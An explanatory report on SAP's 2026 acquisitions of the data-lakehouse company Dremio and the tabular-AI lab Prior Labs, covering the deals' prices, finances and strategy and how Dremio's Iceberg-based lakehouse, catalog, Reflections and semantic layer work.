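# SAP's purchases of Dremio and Prior Labs

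## The two purchases and the companies behind them

SAP is a German company whose software large organizations use to keep accounts, order supplies, pay staff and track stock. On May 4, 2026, it announced that it would buy two much smaller companies. Dremio, from California, makes a platform for storing and querying large collections of business data. Prior Labs, from Freiburg in southern Germany, makes AI models that make predictions from tables of data. For example, such a model can use a list of past invoices to estimate which customers will pay their next one late. Both purchases closed in July 2026. SAP paid about €0.5 billion in cash for Dremio and €0.4 billion for Prior Labs, according to its half-year report (SAP, 2026).

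### SAP and its customers' tables

SAP's core product is ERP (enterprise resource planning) software, which records a company's orders, invoices, stock, payroll and accounts. SAP's *Global Company Information* lists revenue of €36.8 billion for 2025, more than 110,000 employees and over 300 million users of its cloud software. SAP reported €12.2 billion in cloud revenue for the first half of 2026, 88% of it from its suite of cloud ERP programs.

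A large customer usually runs several SAP programs. According to SAP Press' *What is SAP Business Data Cloud*, S/4HANA holds finance data, SuccessFactors holds personnel data and Ariba holds procurement data, often alongside an older SAP data warehouse and a few tools from other vendors.

Most of what these programs record is stored in tables. In a table of invoices, for example, each row is an invoice, and the columns hold the customer, the amount, the due date and the payment date. Such data are called tabular or structured data. SAP says a company could use its tables to predict payment delays, supplier risks, and which customers are likely to leave or buy more. Kevin Petrie, an analyst at the research firm BARC U.S., told TechTarget (2026) that SAP specializes in structured data, which remain the leading input for AI projects.

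Tables are also hard for AI to analyze. *AI has struggled to analyze tables and spreadsheets* (Kahn, 2025) gives the usual reasons: tables mix words with numbers, the numbers come in different units, and it often takes knowledge of the field to see which cells affect others.

Four SAP products come up again and again in connection with the purchases:

- SAP Business Data Cloud is SAP's platform for analyzing data from its own and other companies' software.
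- SAP HANA Cloud is a database that holds data in memory, so that transactions and analyses run fast.
- SAP AI Core is the service through which customers run AI models.
- Joule is SAP's assistant and family of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and use software tools as they go.

Business Data Cloud matters most here because all three companies that SAP bought in 2026 are to feed into it. SAP developed it with Databricks, an American data company, and introduced it in February 2025. SAP describes it as a managed service that unifies and governs SAP data and connects it with data from elsewhere. Dremio is supposed to strengthen the connection with outside data.

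SAP's plans for Joule explain much of the timing. SAP designed Joule to help individual users and now wants it to coordinate agents that run whole business processes, with people stepping in for critical decisions. SAP calls this the Autonomous Enterprise and presented it at its Sapphire conference in May 2026, about a week after announcing the two deals. It expects to have more than 400 agents in use by the end of the year. An agent that chases debts or reorders parts needs access to the relevant records and some estimate of what will happen next, and the two purchases are meant to provide both.

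### Dremio

Tomer Shiran and Jacques Nadeau founded Dremio in 2015. Both came from MapR, a company that helped large firms set up Hadoop, open-source software for spreading data and computation over many machines. Shiran had spent five years there, and Software Engineering Daily's *Dremio with Tomer Shiran* (2017) traces Dremio to his seeing that big firms had collected enormous amounts of data but still had trouble using them. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz recalls that the founders first worked out of his firm's offices in Menlo Park. They kept the product secret for two years.

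When Dremio launched publicly in 2017, with Shiran as chief executive and Nadeau as chief technology officer, it promised to connect any data source to any analytical tool without first building a central store of all business data. SAP described what it was buying in similar terms nine years later.

*SAP Intends to Acquire Dremio* (Sellakumar and Shiran, 2026) describes how the product grew in stages. Sendur Sellakumar was Dremio's chief executive at the time of the sale. Dremio began as a fast query engine for data lakes, the large pools of raw files that companies had built up and that analysts found too slow to use. Customers turned out not to want to copy everything into the lake, so Dremio then added federated queries, which let a single query read data from several systems without moving it first.

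From early 2021, Dremio rebuilt its engine around Apache Iceberg, an open table format (a public specification that lets different programs treat a set of files as one table). The result is a data lakehouse, cheap file storage organized so that people can query and update it like a database. Dremio and Snowflake, a larger data company, also created Apache Polaris, an open-source catalog that records which tables exist, where their current versions are stored and who may read them.

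Dremio's most recent additions are for AI agents. Agents can send queries through a new interface, and a semantic layer gives them shared definitions of what tables and columns mean in business terms. Without those definitions, an agent that finds a "revenue" column in each of three systems has to guess which one the finance department uses.

SAP says Dremio has thousands of customers, including Shell, TD Bank and Michelin. Reports differ on how much venture capital Dremio had raised. SiliconANGLE's *SAP acquires Dremio, Prior Labs to enhance its tabular AI capabilities* (2026) puts the figure at more than $300 million, while TechTarget puts it at $410 million.

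### Prior Labs

When Prior Labs agreed to the sale, it was about 18 months old and had raised €9 million. It came out of research at the University of Freiburg, where Frank Hutter led the team that developed TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Such a model trains once on many tables and then predicts on new ones without further training. The team described TabPFN in *Nature* in January 2025, and by May 2026 other researchers had cited the paper more than 1,000 times, according to the University of Freiburg's *From a Nature paper to a billion-dollar investment by SAP* (2026).

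Hutter founded Prior Labs in late 2024 with Noah Hollmann and Sauraj Gambhir. Balderton, the London venture firm that led the funding round, describes Hutter in *Prior Labs raises €9m* as the world's most cited researcher in AutoML (software that automatically trains, tunes and combines many conventional models). Hollmann, a computer scientist, had worked at Google and the consultancy BCG, and Gambhir came from venture capital and corporate acquisitions. The company has its headquarters in Freiburg and offices in Berlin and New York, though some press reports place it in Berlin.

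When Prior Labs announced its funding in February 2025, Kahn reported that SAP was already testing the technology in a proof of concept, and that the investors included the foundation of Hans-Werner Hector, one of SAP's founders. Another early customer was a hedge fund that Hutter could not name. Like many open-source AI companies, Prior Labs planned to give its model away and earn money by tailoring it to particular customers and building applications on top. Hutter counted about one million downloads then, and SAP reported more than three million in its announcement fifteen months later.

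"Eighteen months ago, Prior Labs was a research project," Hutter said at the closing, as quoted in Tech.eu's *SAP acquires Prior Labs just 18 months after launch in EUR1B deal* (2026). The founders sold so soon because they wanted to build models that reason about causes and combine tables with language. In *The Next Chapter for Prior Labs*, Hutter, Hollmann and Gambhir argue that they can do this much faster with SAP, whose customers in finance, healthcare and manufacturing hold the kind of messy data they want to test their models on. Money also mattered, as SAP has promised to invest more than €1 billion in the lab over four years, separate from the purchase price.

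Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agreed to join Prior Labs' scientific advisory board.

### Reltio and the order of events

SAP had started buying five weeks earlier with Reltio, a Californian company more than 15 years old that sells software for master data management. Master data are a company's records of the things it deals with repeatedly, such as customers, suppliers, products, locations and employees. The same firm may appear as "Müller GmbH" in the sales department's records, as "Mueller, Munich" in the billing department's, and as a supplier under a third spelling in the purchasing department's. Reltio's software detects that the three entries refer to one firm and merges them into what SAP calls a "golden record". Between the closing of the purchase and the end of June, Reltio contributed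 €25 million in revenue and a loss after tax of €10 million to SAP's results.

| Company | What it makes | SAP announced the deal | The deal closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reltio | Software that reconciles duplicate records | March 27, 2026 | May 7, 2026 |
| Dremio | A data lakehouse | May 4, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| Prior Labs | Tabular foundation models | May 4, 2026 | July 16, 2026 |

All three deals closed within the periods SAP had forecast, after regulators approved them. SAP completed the Prior Labs purchase on July 16 and announced it the next day (SAP, 2026), so news reports such as *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* (Stan, 2026) give the date as July 17. The first visible product followed on September 15, when SAP made a new Prior Labs model, TabPFN-3.5 Plus, available to customers through AI Core (SAP, 2026).

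TechTarget describes the deals as part of a wave of consolidation that began with Salesforce's purchase of the data company Informatica, which closed in November 2025, and continued with IBM's purchase of Confluent in December. By late October 2026, SAP had also agreed to buy TechWolf, a Belgian company whose AI software analyzes the work that employees do.

According to SAP, each of its three purchases from the first half of 2026 supplies a different part of what an agent needs. If an agent is handling late payments, for example, Reltio establishes that three entries refer to the same customer. Dremio lets the agent query that customer's invoices in SAP together with data from another vendor's program, such as the customer's complaints. A table model estimates how likely the next invoice is to go unpaid, and a Joule agent acts on the estimate, perhaps by sending a reminder early.

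SAP already had its own table model, SAP-RPT-1, for that third step. In its half-year report, SAP assigns its own models to SAP business data and Prior Labs' models to "any tabular data".

In *SAP Is Targeting The AI Data Control Plane*, the analyst firm Forrester advises technology managers to treat the Dremio and Prior Labs deals as one coordinated move. Forrester thinks SAP wants Business Data Cloud to govern which data AI systems can reach and how they use it.

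### SAP's case in five premises

SAP's announcements contain an argument for its decisions, though SAP has never set it out formally. Premises 1 and 2 support the purchase of Dremio, and premises 3 and 4 support the purchase of Prior Labs. Premise 5 concerns how SAP will run the two companies it now owns. The premises are largely independent, so any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

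1. Business AI stalls because the data are not ready. SAP holds that most corporate AI projects fail through no fault of the AI. The data lie scattered over many systems, in proprietary formats, without the business context that gives them meaning. Pilot projects then cannot grow, engineers do the same work twice, and companies cannot explain how an AI system reached a decision.

2. An open lakehouse can join SAP data with other data without moving them. With Dremio, SAP plans to make Iceberg the foundation of Business Data Cloud and to add a catalog built on Polaris, which SAP's and other vendors' programs can both use. Federated queries are to reach every other source that a company has. SAP says that this will require no data movement and no conversion between formats.

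3. Language models predict poorly from tables. In the words of SAP, they have "only a rudimentary understanding of tables, numbers and statistics". Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, goes further and says that the greatest untapped opportunity in business AI was never the language model. It was AI built for structured data.

4. Tabular foundation models predict well without training. A user supplies some records whose outcome is known, and the model predicts the outcome for new ones at once, with its parameters unchanged. SAP's evidence is that TabPFN-2.6, the current version in May 2026, led TabArena, a public benchmark that ranks methods of prediction on real tables. SAP adds that the model instantly matches the accuracy of an AutoML system that runs for four hours.

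5. SAP can own both companies and keep them open, and Prior Labs independent. For Dremio, this means continued investment in the open-source projects that the company helped to build, among them Iceberg and Polaris. For Prior Labs, it means that the lab remains a separate legal entity with its own brand, staff and research program. "Our models stay open, our research stays public", wrote Hutter, Hollmann and Gambhir, in *Acquisition Closed*, on the day the sale went through.

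## What SAP paid and what it has promised to invest

SAP paid about €0.9 billion in cash for the two companies. It has separately promised to invest more than €1 billion in Prior Labs' future research, a figure some outlets have confused with the purchase price. SAP expects the two companies to lower its 2026 operating profit by more than €100 million because they cost more to run than they earn.

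### The purchase prices

SAP did not disclose the terms in May, as SiliconANGLE noted. It disclosed the prices on July 23, in a note to its half-year report. Cash made up most of what SAP paid each company's owners. SAP had owned the companies for less than three weeks by then and had not finished calculating the rest.

The accounts for Reltio, whose software reconciles duplicate records, are further along and can be used to estimate what the rest of the Dremio and Prior Labs prices might be. SAP paid €979 million of Reltio's price in cash. Another €96 million was for employees' share awards, which SAP exchanged for later cash payments. If the proportions were the same for Dremio and Prior Labs, their full prices would be about €0.55 billion and €0.44 billion.

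| Company | Cash | Full price, as of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reltio | €979 million | €1,076 million |
| Dremio | about €0.5 billion | not final |
| Prior Labs | about €0.4 billion | not final |

Even a final purchase price can exclude some payments to employees. SAP includes in the price the part of the Reltio awards that employees had already earned, but counts the part they will earn by staying on as pay in the years to come. A lab like Prior Labs depends heavily on its researchers, and any similar payments to keep them would also be counted as pay.

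SAP valued Reltio at €1,132 million, including a small stake it already held. Of that, €431 million was identifiable net assets, such as software and cash. The other €701 million was goodwill, which SAP says consists largely of expected synergies and the skills of the staff. SAP did not yet have such a breakdown for Dremio or Prior Labs.

The three deals together took about €1.9 billion in cash. SAP could easily afford that, since it spent €2.6 billion on buying back its own shares in the first half of 2026 and expects about €10 billion of free cash flow for the year. It still sold €3.5 billion of bonds on May 28, due in two, three, five and seven years, according to SAP's *Quarterly Statement Q2 2026* (2026). SAP said the money was for general purposes, including the recent acquisitions, but did not say how much would go to them. Its outstanding bonds grew by only €2.4 billion in the first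 half of the year, to €8.05 billion, so about €1.1 billion of the new borrowing in effect replaced older bonds.

### The promised billion

SAP promised the investment in Prior Labs on the day it announced the purchase, and SiliconANGLE correctly reported it as $1.17 billion over four years for AI research. When the deal closed in July, Tech.eu wrote that SAP had acquired Prior Labs "for over €1 billion", about two and a half times the cash that SAP paid. Later in the same article, Tech.eu wrote that SAP's investment would fund infrastructure, hiring and long-term research, which money paid to the former owners would not do. The mistake was easy to make because SAP did not publish the price until six days after it announced the closing.

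Spread evenly, the promised investment comes to €250 million a year. SAP spent €3,546 million on research and development in the first half of 2026, or about €7.1 billion at an annual rate, so Prior Labs would get about 3.5% of that. SAP had already increased its half-year research spending by a similar amount, about €255 million, since the first half of 2025 without buying a laboratory.

The same €250 million a year is a very large sum for Prior Labs, which at that rate would spend its entire €9 million of venture funding in about two weeks. SAP's research and development department costs roughly €185,000 a year per employee, so €250 million would pay for about 1,350 people. Prior Labs will presumably hire far fewer and spend much of the money on computing.

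SAP's public statements do not make the promise binding. In the half-year report, SAP says it is "committed to invest" in making Prior Labs a leading lab for structured data, but gives no amount or period. The report carries the standard warning that plans may change and that SAP has no duty to update them unless the law requires it. The purchase contract might go further, because founders who sell to a large company can negotiate a minimum budget. SAP has not published the contract, and outsiders could not enforce such a clause. Prior Labs is in a weak position to insist on the money, because SAP now owns the whole company.

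Salaries and computing for the lab clearly count as investment, but SAP has not said whether the time its own engineers spend building TabPFN into SAP products counts too. Its promise to keep investing in Dremio's open-source projects is vaguer, since SAP (2026) gave no amount.

### The effect on profit

On July 23, SAP lowered its forecast for 2026 operating profit from €11.9–12.3 billion to €11.8–12.2 billion. The only reason it gave was that Dremio and Prior Labs would reduce profit by more than €100 million.

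The €100 million does not include the purchase prices. SAP's forecast is for "non-IFRS" operating profit, which leaves out some items that international accounting rules (IFRS) require, including acquisition-related charges such as the gradual write-down of purchased software. The figure mostly reflects the two companies' revenue minus salaries, computing and other running costs.

The cut is less than 1% of the forecast, but it covers less than half a year, since both deals closed in July. At the same rate, the two companies would cost SAP more than €200 million in a full year. Dominik Asam, SAP's finance chief, told reporters that the change was "driven solely by mergers and acquisitions" (Marchandon, 2026, *SAP trims 2026 profit goal, signalling cost of AI push*). SAP left its revenue forecasts unchanged, so it expected the two companies to bring in too little revenue to affect them.

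In SAP's third-quarter results of October 21, Reltio, Dremio and Prior Labs together added €49 million to revenue and reduced operating profit by €39 million on a non-IFRS basis, or €59 million under IFRS, according to 鲍 (2026) in *欧洲最大软件公司SAP三季度营收首破100亿欧元，云积压订单增长28%再新高*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

Most of that revenue was probably Reltio's. Reltio's €25 million of revenue up to the end of June came in over 55 days, with a loss of about €8 million on the non-IFRS measure, so it cost about €33 million to run. Scaling those figures up to a full quarter and subtracting them from the totals gives an estimate for the other two companies:

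| Third quarter of 2026 | All three companies | Reltio, estimated | Dremio and Prior Labs, estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | €49 million | €42 million | €7 million |
| Running costs | €88 million | €55 million | €33 million |
| Loss (non-IFRS) | €39 million | €13 million | €26 million |

The accuracy of the last column depends on the assumption that Reltio's business runs evenly over the year. Accounting rules can also reduce an acquired company's revenue in its first months, because the buyer revalues contracts that customers have already paid for. Still, €7 million in a quarter is very little for two companies that cost €0.9 billion. SAP paid about seven times annual revenue for Reltio and, on these estimates, around 30 times for Dremio and Prior Labs together. Even if their true revenue were double the estimate, the multiple would be about twice Reltio's.

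The estimate also suggests that the promised investment in Prior Labs had barely begun by the end of September. Spread evenly, it would come to about €62 million a quarter, nearly twice what Dremio and Prior Labs together seem to have spent. But SAP had owned the lab for only 11 weeks, and it may have recorded some of the spending elsewhere. For example, it would spread the cost of any computers it buys for the lab over the years they are used.

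If SAP's July forecast is right, the losses will grow quickly. Even if the whole €39 million came from Dremio and Prior Labs, they would have to lose more than €61 million in the fourth quarter to exceed €100 million for the year. EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion in Quarterly Revenue* (2026) reports that SAP kept its profit forecast at €11.8–12.2 billion in October, but that range is wide enough that a smaller loss would not require SAP to change it. Once SAP spends the full €250 million a year, Prior Labs will cost it about 2% of its current operating profit, less whatever the lab earns.

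### What investors had put in

Dremio had raised far more money than Prior Labs, but SAP paid only slightly more for it. Press reports give two totals for Dremio's funding, the higher of which is $410 million. Dremio gave that same figure after its last known round, in January 2022, while StorageNewsletter's *Dremio Closed $160 Million Series E Funding Round* (2022) gives $412.5 million. Dremio (2022) announced that investors put in $160 million in that round at a valuation of $2 billion, twice that of a year before.

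SAP's €0.5 billion is about $570 million at the July 2026 exchange rate. That is about 1.4 times what investors had put into Dremio and a little over a quarter of its 2022 valuation of $2 billion. Share awards and other items may raise the final price somewhat, but it will stay far below that valuation.

However, a private valuation is less reliable than it looks, because it is the price investors paid for the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares. In January 2022, investors bought about 8% of Dremio, and nobody had offered $2 billion for the whole company.

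New investors in startups also usually get the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold. An 8% share of $570 million is about $46 million, but with this right the investors who put in $160 million could recover all of it. They would have earned no return over four years, and the founders and employees would have borne more of the fall in value. Dremio's terms are private, so how the money was divided is unknown.

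The $2 billion valuation also dates from early 2022, the end of a boom in technology shares, whereas 2026 was a bad year to sell a software company. The low price suggests that Dremio's owners no longer expected to reach $2 billion on their own or to find a buyer who would pay it. It does not show that the technology is poor, since a good product can sell slowly when larger rivals offer something similar. SAP did not necessarily get a bargain either, because the $2 billion rested on growth that investors expected in 2022, when Dremio said its revenue had doubled for several years in a row, and the estimate above suggests that revenue in 2026 was small.

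By contrast, SAP paid about 44 times the €9 million that Prior Labs had raised. The price was a smaller multiple of the lab's earlier value, because investors in a first round buy only part of a company. Prior Labs has not published a valuation, but if the investors had bought a fifth of it, for example, they would have valued it at €45 million, and SAP's price would be about nine times that.

Either way, SAP paid for what it expects Prior Labs to do, since the lab had little revenue. The price shows how much SAP wanted the team and its models, and perhaps how few such teams were available. Tests of accuracy, not the price, would show whether the models predict well enough to justify what SAP paid.

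### The share price

SAP's shares fell by about €75 in the first half of 2026. Investors feared that AI would compete with conventional business software, according to trend's *SAP wächst stark im Cloudbestand und wird optimistischer* (2026), and the shares dropped below €130 in July. 鲍 dates the low to July 23, the day SAP lowered its profit forecast. By October 21 the shares had risen more than 60% from that low. BFM Bourse's *SAP en léger repli malgré des résultats trimestriels meilleurs que prévu* reports that they slipped 0.9% to €206.80 the next day, while the Frankfurt market fell slightly more.

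It is hard to tell from these share price moves what investors think of Dremio or Prior Labs. SAP has about 1.15 billion shares outstanding, so a fall of €75 erased about €87 billion of market value, more than 45 times the cash SAP paid for all three companies. The €0.9 billion for Dremio and Prior Labs comes to less than €1 per share, about half of the move on October 22, a quiet day. SAP also announced the forecast cut with the rest of its second-quarter results, including 24% growth in cloud revenue at constant exchange rates, and investors reacted to all of it at once.

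## How Dremio's data lakehouse works

People and programs query Dremio's lakehouse in SQL, the standard language for querying tables. Several of the lakehouse's parts are open source, so SAP could have used them without buying Dremio.

### The same sales records in four systems

Suppose a retailer records every sale as a row with a date, a customer, a product, a region and an amount.

A transactional database suits the checkout. It usually stores all the values of a row together, so it can add a sale or correct an amount in milliseconds, and it never leaves a sale half recorded. Adding up three years of sales takes much longer, because the database has to read whole rows to get at the amounts. (SAP's in-memory database, HANA Cloud, avoids much of this delay, but memory costs more than disk.)

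A data warehouse is a separate database for analysis. It stores the values in each column together, so a program that adds up the amounts can skip the other columns. But someone has to copy the sales into the warehouse first, and the big commercial warehouses are closed systems. *Towards Unified File Management for Data Lakehouse Systems* (Oh, Kimball et al., 2026) points out that many of these warehouses' advanced features do not work on data stored outside them.

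In a data lake, the retailer can keep sales files, web logs and photographs cheaply in cloud storage such as Amazon's S3, and any program can read them. But a plain lake has no reliable record of which files currently make up the sales table. If a program is halfway through replacing the March files, a query may count some sales twice and miss others.

A lakehouse keeps the lake's files and adds that record. The retailer can then add, correct and delete sales safely, and analyze them with programs from several vendors without loading them into a warehouse. It still needs the database at the checkout, because each separate change to a lakehouse table is slow.

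### How Iceberg finds the right files

Apache Iceberg, the open table format that Dremio uses, specifies how to keep the record. Apache Iceberg's *Iceberg Table Spec* puts several layers between a table's name and its rows. An engine (a program that runs queries) works through them in this order:

1. The catalog holds the table's name and the location of its current metadata file.
2. The metadata file lists the table's columns, the rule for dividing it up (by month, for example) and its snapshots. A snapshot is the state of the whole table at one moment.
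3. Each snapshot has a manifest list, which names the snapshot's manifests and gives the range of months that each one covers.
4. A manifest has an entry for each of its data files, with the file's location, month and number of rows, and usually the lowest and highest value in each column.
5. The data files hold the sales themselves, typically in Parquet, a file format that stores each column together.

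Suppose the 2025 sales table consists of 1,200 data files of 100 MB each, with 100 files and one manifest per month. An analyst asks for total sales in March. The engine gets the location of the metadata file from the catalog, reads that file and opens the current manifest list. Eleven of the 12 entries in the list cover other months, so the engine skips those manifests and the 1,100 data files they describe. It reads the March manifest and then the 100 data files it lists.

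The engine has opened 103 files and reduced the data from 120 GB to 10 GB. If the amounts take up a tenth of each Parquet file, the engine reads only about 1 GB.

Real manifests may not be divided so neatly by month. If each of the 12 manifests listed files from every month, the engine would have to read all 12, but it would still skip the 1,100 data files because each entry gives the file's month.

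Older data lakes could skip months too, by keeping each month in its own folder. The engine then had to request a list of the files in the folder, which Oh and colleagues describe as a severe bottleneck for tables with millions of files. Folders also didn't help the engine skip files within a month. With Iceberg, an engine looking for March sales above €1 million can skip a file whose highest amount is €40,000.

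This works badly when the values are scattered. Suppose the analyst wants one customer's purchases in March, and customer numbers run from 1 to 90,000. If the files store sales in order of time, almost every file will contain both low and high customer numbers. The customer's number then falls within the range of all 100 files, so the engine has to read them all. *Optimizing Data Lakes' Queries* (2025) gives this as the main reason that engines still read many irrelevant files despite table formats. Dremio can sort a table by customer to narrow the ranges, but this usually leaves the table less well sorted for other kinds of query.

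### How a table changes

No program may change an Iceberg file after writing it. If a shop reports some March sales late, a program puts them in a new data file, the 1,201st. It then writes a new manifest for that file, a new manifest list that refers to the 12 old manifests and the new one, and a new metadata file that includes the new snapshot. According to Dremio, the new list reuses the old manifests without copying them.

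Up to this point, no query can read the late sales. The program now sends the catalog a request to replace the old metadata file's location with the new one's. The catalog does this in a single step, so every query reads either all the late sales or none of them. A query that began earlier keeps using the old snapshot without waiting.

Two programs may try to change the table at once. Suppose both start from version 7, one to add late sales for March and the other for October. The March program finishes first, and the catalog replaces version 7 with version 8. When the October program tries to replace version 7, the catalog rejects the change because version 7 is no longer current. The October program then reads version 8, writes a manifest list that includes both sets of late sales, and tries again with version 9. It can keep the data file and manifest it has already written. Vanlightly's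 *Understanding Apache Iceberg's Consistency Model Part 1* works through a similar collision.

Additions can always go through on a later attempt, but other changes need a check first. A program that merges the 100 March files into ten larger ones must confirm that all 100 are still in the table. Otherwise it could bring back sales that someone deleted in the meantime. To delete a single sale, a program adds a small file that marks the row's position, and engines skip that row when they read the data.

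Old snapshots stay readable because their files remain in storage. An auditor can query the table as it stood before the late sales arrived, and a company can check which figures an AI agent had when it made a decision. Old files cost money to store, so companies set a period after which snapshots expire. A cleanup program then deletes the files that no remaining snapshot uses. Oh et al. warn that a job that runs longer than this period can lose files it is still reading.

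### How Polaris grants access

Engines communicate with the Polaris catalog through the Iceberg REST interface, a standard set of web requests, so different companies' engines can share one catalog. In Apache Polaris' example, Bob creates a table with Apache Spark, a widely used open-source engine, and Alice reads it with Snowflake.

When someone queries the sales table through Dremio, access works as follows, according to Dremio:

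1. Dremio logs in to the catalog under its own identity.
2. It requests the sales table by name.
3. The catalog checks whether that identity has permission to read the table.
4. If so, the catalog returns the table's metadata and a temporary key to its files.
5. Dremio uses the key to read the files directly from cloud storage. The key soon expires.

Without temporary keys, an administrator would have to give each engine a permanent one, often for a whole storage area. On Amazon S3, Polaris gets a temporary key from Amazon's security service and limits it to the table's location and to permitted operations such as reading. Apache Polaris' *Vended Credentials Reference* notes that temporary keys on Azure can last at most seven days.

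Dremio had to change its engine to work this way. It used to check folders for files, which temporary keys often don't allow, so it now uses Iceberg's metadata to find them. It also had to stop its caches from using expired keys.

The method has some gaps. A key opens whole files, so it cannot hide a salary column or one region's rows. Dremio's rules for rows and columns apply only in its own engine, so another engine with access to the same files would need its own rules. Polaris can list tables that another company's catalog manages, but only for reading. The temporary keys also do not work with all storage. In *Using Apache Polaris with FlashBlade*, the storage maker Everpure tells customers to use permanent keys because Polaris requests temporary ones in a way that its FlashBlade systems do not support.

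### Why Arrow saves copying

After an engine reads the data, it often has to pass results to another program, which may arrange tables differently in memory. One program may store each sale's date, customer and amount together, while another may store all the dates, then all the customers, then all the amounts. To exchange a table, the sender converts it into a transfer format, and the receiver converts it again.

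Cook, Li and Topol (2025) report in *How the Apache Arrow Format Accelerates Query Result Transfer* that these conversions took 90% or more of the total query time in many real cases they have seen. They published this on the Arrow project's own blog and gave no details of the queries, so the figure is better evidence of how bad the problem can get than of how bad it usually is.

Apache Arrow, which Dremio helped create, is a standard way to lay out data in columns that stays the same in memory, on the network and on disk. When one program sends data to another and both use Arrow, the receiver can process the data as it arrives, without converting or copying it. Columns also speed up calculations, because a processor can add several neighboring values with one instruction.

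Dremio uses Arrow in memory and can send results in the same layout, which avoids converting them. This saves the most work when a program fetches millions of rows, for example to give a table model the payment history of every customer. It saves almost nothing for an AI agent that needs a single total. An engine must still decompress Parquet files before it can hold their data in Arrow's layout, and a program that needs data arranged by row must still convert the results.

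### Reflections

Dremio can avoid much of the work of a query by computing and storing parts of the answer in advance. It calls these results Reflections. Dremio's *Optimize Performance* describes aggregate Reflections, which store totals, and raw Reflections, which store a copy of the rows, perhaps with fewer columns or in a different order.

Suppose the retailer has 50 million sales, and an aggregate Reflection stores the total for each combination of region, product and month. With 10 regions, 500 products and 12 months, the Reflection has at most 60,000 rows. When an analyst asks for sales by region, Dremio can add up those rows instead of the 50 million sales. The same Reflection works for totals by product, by month or by any combination of the three. It cannot supply totals by customer because it does not include customer data.

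The analyst does not need to know the Reflection exists. Dremio's planner, the part of the engine that chooses how to run a query, identifies the tables, filters and totals in the query. It then looks for Reflections that would give the same answer, estimates the computing resources each option would use, and picks the one that would use the least.

Reflections go out of date when the underlying data change. By default, Dremio refreshes them every hour and stops using them three hours after the last refresh, according to Dremio's *Refresh Reflections*. If refreshes keep failing, an answer can be about three hours old. Dremio can refresh sooner with Iceberg tables, because it can check their metadata for a new snapshot. For Reflections that Dremio manages itself, it checks every 10 seconds, according to Dremio's *Autonomous Reflections Enterprise*. Most other sources have no such metadata,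 so Dremio relies on the schedule.

Dremio's *Reflection on view is substituted in query against a physical dataset* describes a user who queried a table directly and found the newest records missing, because the planner had used a Reflection that was out of date but had not yet expired. Such a delay hardly matters in a monthly report, but an agent that chases late payments could send a reminder to a customer who paid an hour ago.

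Refreshing a Reflection can also take a lot of computation. If a program has only added rows to an Iceberg table, Dremio usually needs to read only the new rows. But if a Reflection combines several tables and more than one of them has changed, Dremio rebuilds it from scratch. For data outside Iceberg and Parquet, Dremio rebuilds any Reflection that combines tables, even if only one of them has changed.

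Dremio can choose which Reflections to create. Every night it analyzes the last seven days of queries and creates Reflections for the frequent and resource-intensive ones, according to Dremio's *Autonomous Reflections*. This suits dashboards, which repeat the same queries daily. It probably helps less with agents that keep running new queries.

### Federated queries

A company's data will never all be in Iceberg tables. Dremio's *Manage Sources* lists more than a dozen databases that Dremio can query in place, including Oracle, Snowflake and SAP HANA.

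When a query combines data from two systems, Dremio sends as much of the query as it can to the source, a technique called pushdown. This avoids the simpler approach of fetching both tables in full and matching them up in Dremio. Dremio's *Identify pushdown SQL from raw query profiles* gives an example in which customers and sales are in an Oracle database and product names are in an Iceberg table on S3. The user wants to know how much each customer spent on each product, with the product's name.

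Dremio translates the part of the query about customers and sales into Oracle's version of SQL and sends it to Oracle. Oracle matches customers to sales, adds up the amounts and returns one row for each customer and product. Dremio then reads the product names from S3 and adds them to these rows. If the user had asked only about March, Dremio could have sent that condition too, and Oracle would have returned only the March totals. The individual sales never leave Oracle, but the totals cross the network each time someone runs the query.

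Pushdown may return large results slowly, because Dremio gives each request a single thread and so cannot split the work among processors. It can also affect totals, because databases differ in how they compare text. If a database treats "müller" and "Müller" as the same customer while Dremio treats them as two, the totals depend on which system did the adding. Dremio therefore requires a particular comparison rule, and customers whose database uses another one need a workaround.

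Some filters are known only once a query is running. Suppose a user asks for all sales of recalled products, and the list of recalls is in an Iceberg table while the sales are in another database. Dremio has to read the list before it can tell the other database which products to look for. In *Filter not pushing down to Postgres on JOIN*, a thread on Dremio's user forum, rcosta.esapiens found that version 25.0 did not send such filters to a PostgreSQL database. Dremio now lists this kind of filtering for relational databases. The Trino project, whose open-source engine also runs federated queries, likewise warns that pushdown depends on the connector for each source, so a company has to test its own systems.

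### The semantic layer

An AI agent can write valid SQL and still get the wrong number. If someone asks for net revenue, the agent could add up the "amount" column and include refunds, test orders and payments that never went through.

Dremio's *Semantic Layer for AI Agents* describes putting such rules into a view, which is a saved query that people and programs can use like a table. The net revenue view leaves out refunds, test accounts and unsettled transactions. When an agent queries the view, Dremio's engine applies the rules, so the language model does not have to.

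The semantic layer also contains labels and descriptions of tables and columns. An agent first searches these for data about revenue. Dremio's MCP server then gives it the columns' names and descriptions. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools.) The agent writes a query, and Dremio runs it with the user's access rights, so an agent working for someone who isn't allowed to see salaries can't see them either.

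Views are a stronger safeguard than descriptions. A description only helps the model choose what to query, so an agent with access to the raw sales table might still query it and count the refunds. A company can prevent this by giving agents access only to the views.

Dremio offers to have AI write descriptions where people have not, and in *Data Meaning* it recommends that a company's data team review the drafts. The review matters because every agent that reads a plausible but wrong description may repeat the mistake.

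### What is open source and what Dremio sells

| Part | Who can use it |
| --- | --- |
| Iceberg, Polaris and Arrow | Anyone, as open-source projects of the Apache Software Foundation |
| The MCP server | Anyone, as open-source software from Dremio |
| Reflections, the query planner and the semantic layer | Dremio's users |
| Automatic management of Reflections | Customers of Dremio's cloud service or Enterprise Edition |

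Dremio also has a Community Edition, which has limited features and is meant for testing. Dremio's commercial catalog is based on Polaris and adds automatic maintenance, such as merging small files.

A customer that left Dremio could keep its Iceberg tables and query them with another engine, but it would lose its Reflections and have to move its views and descriptions to another product. SAP therefore paid for the engine and the features around it, along with engineers who know the open-source projects well.

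### Speed, cost and small writes

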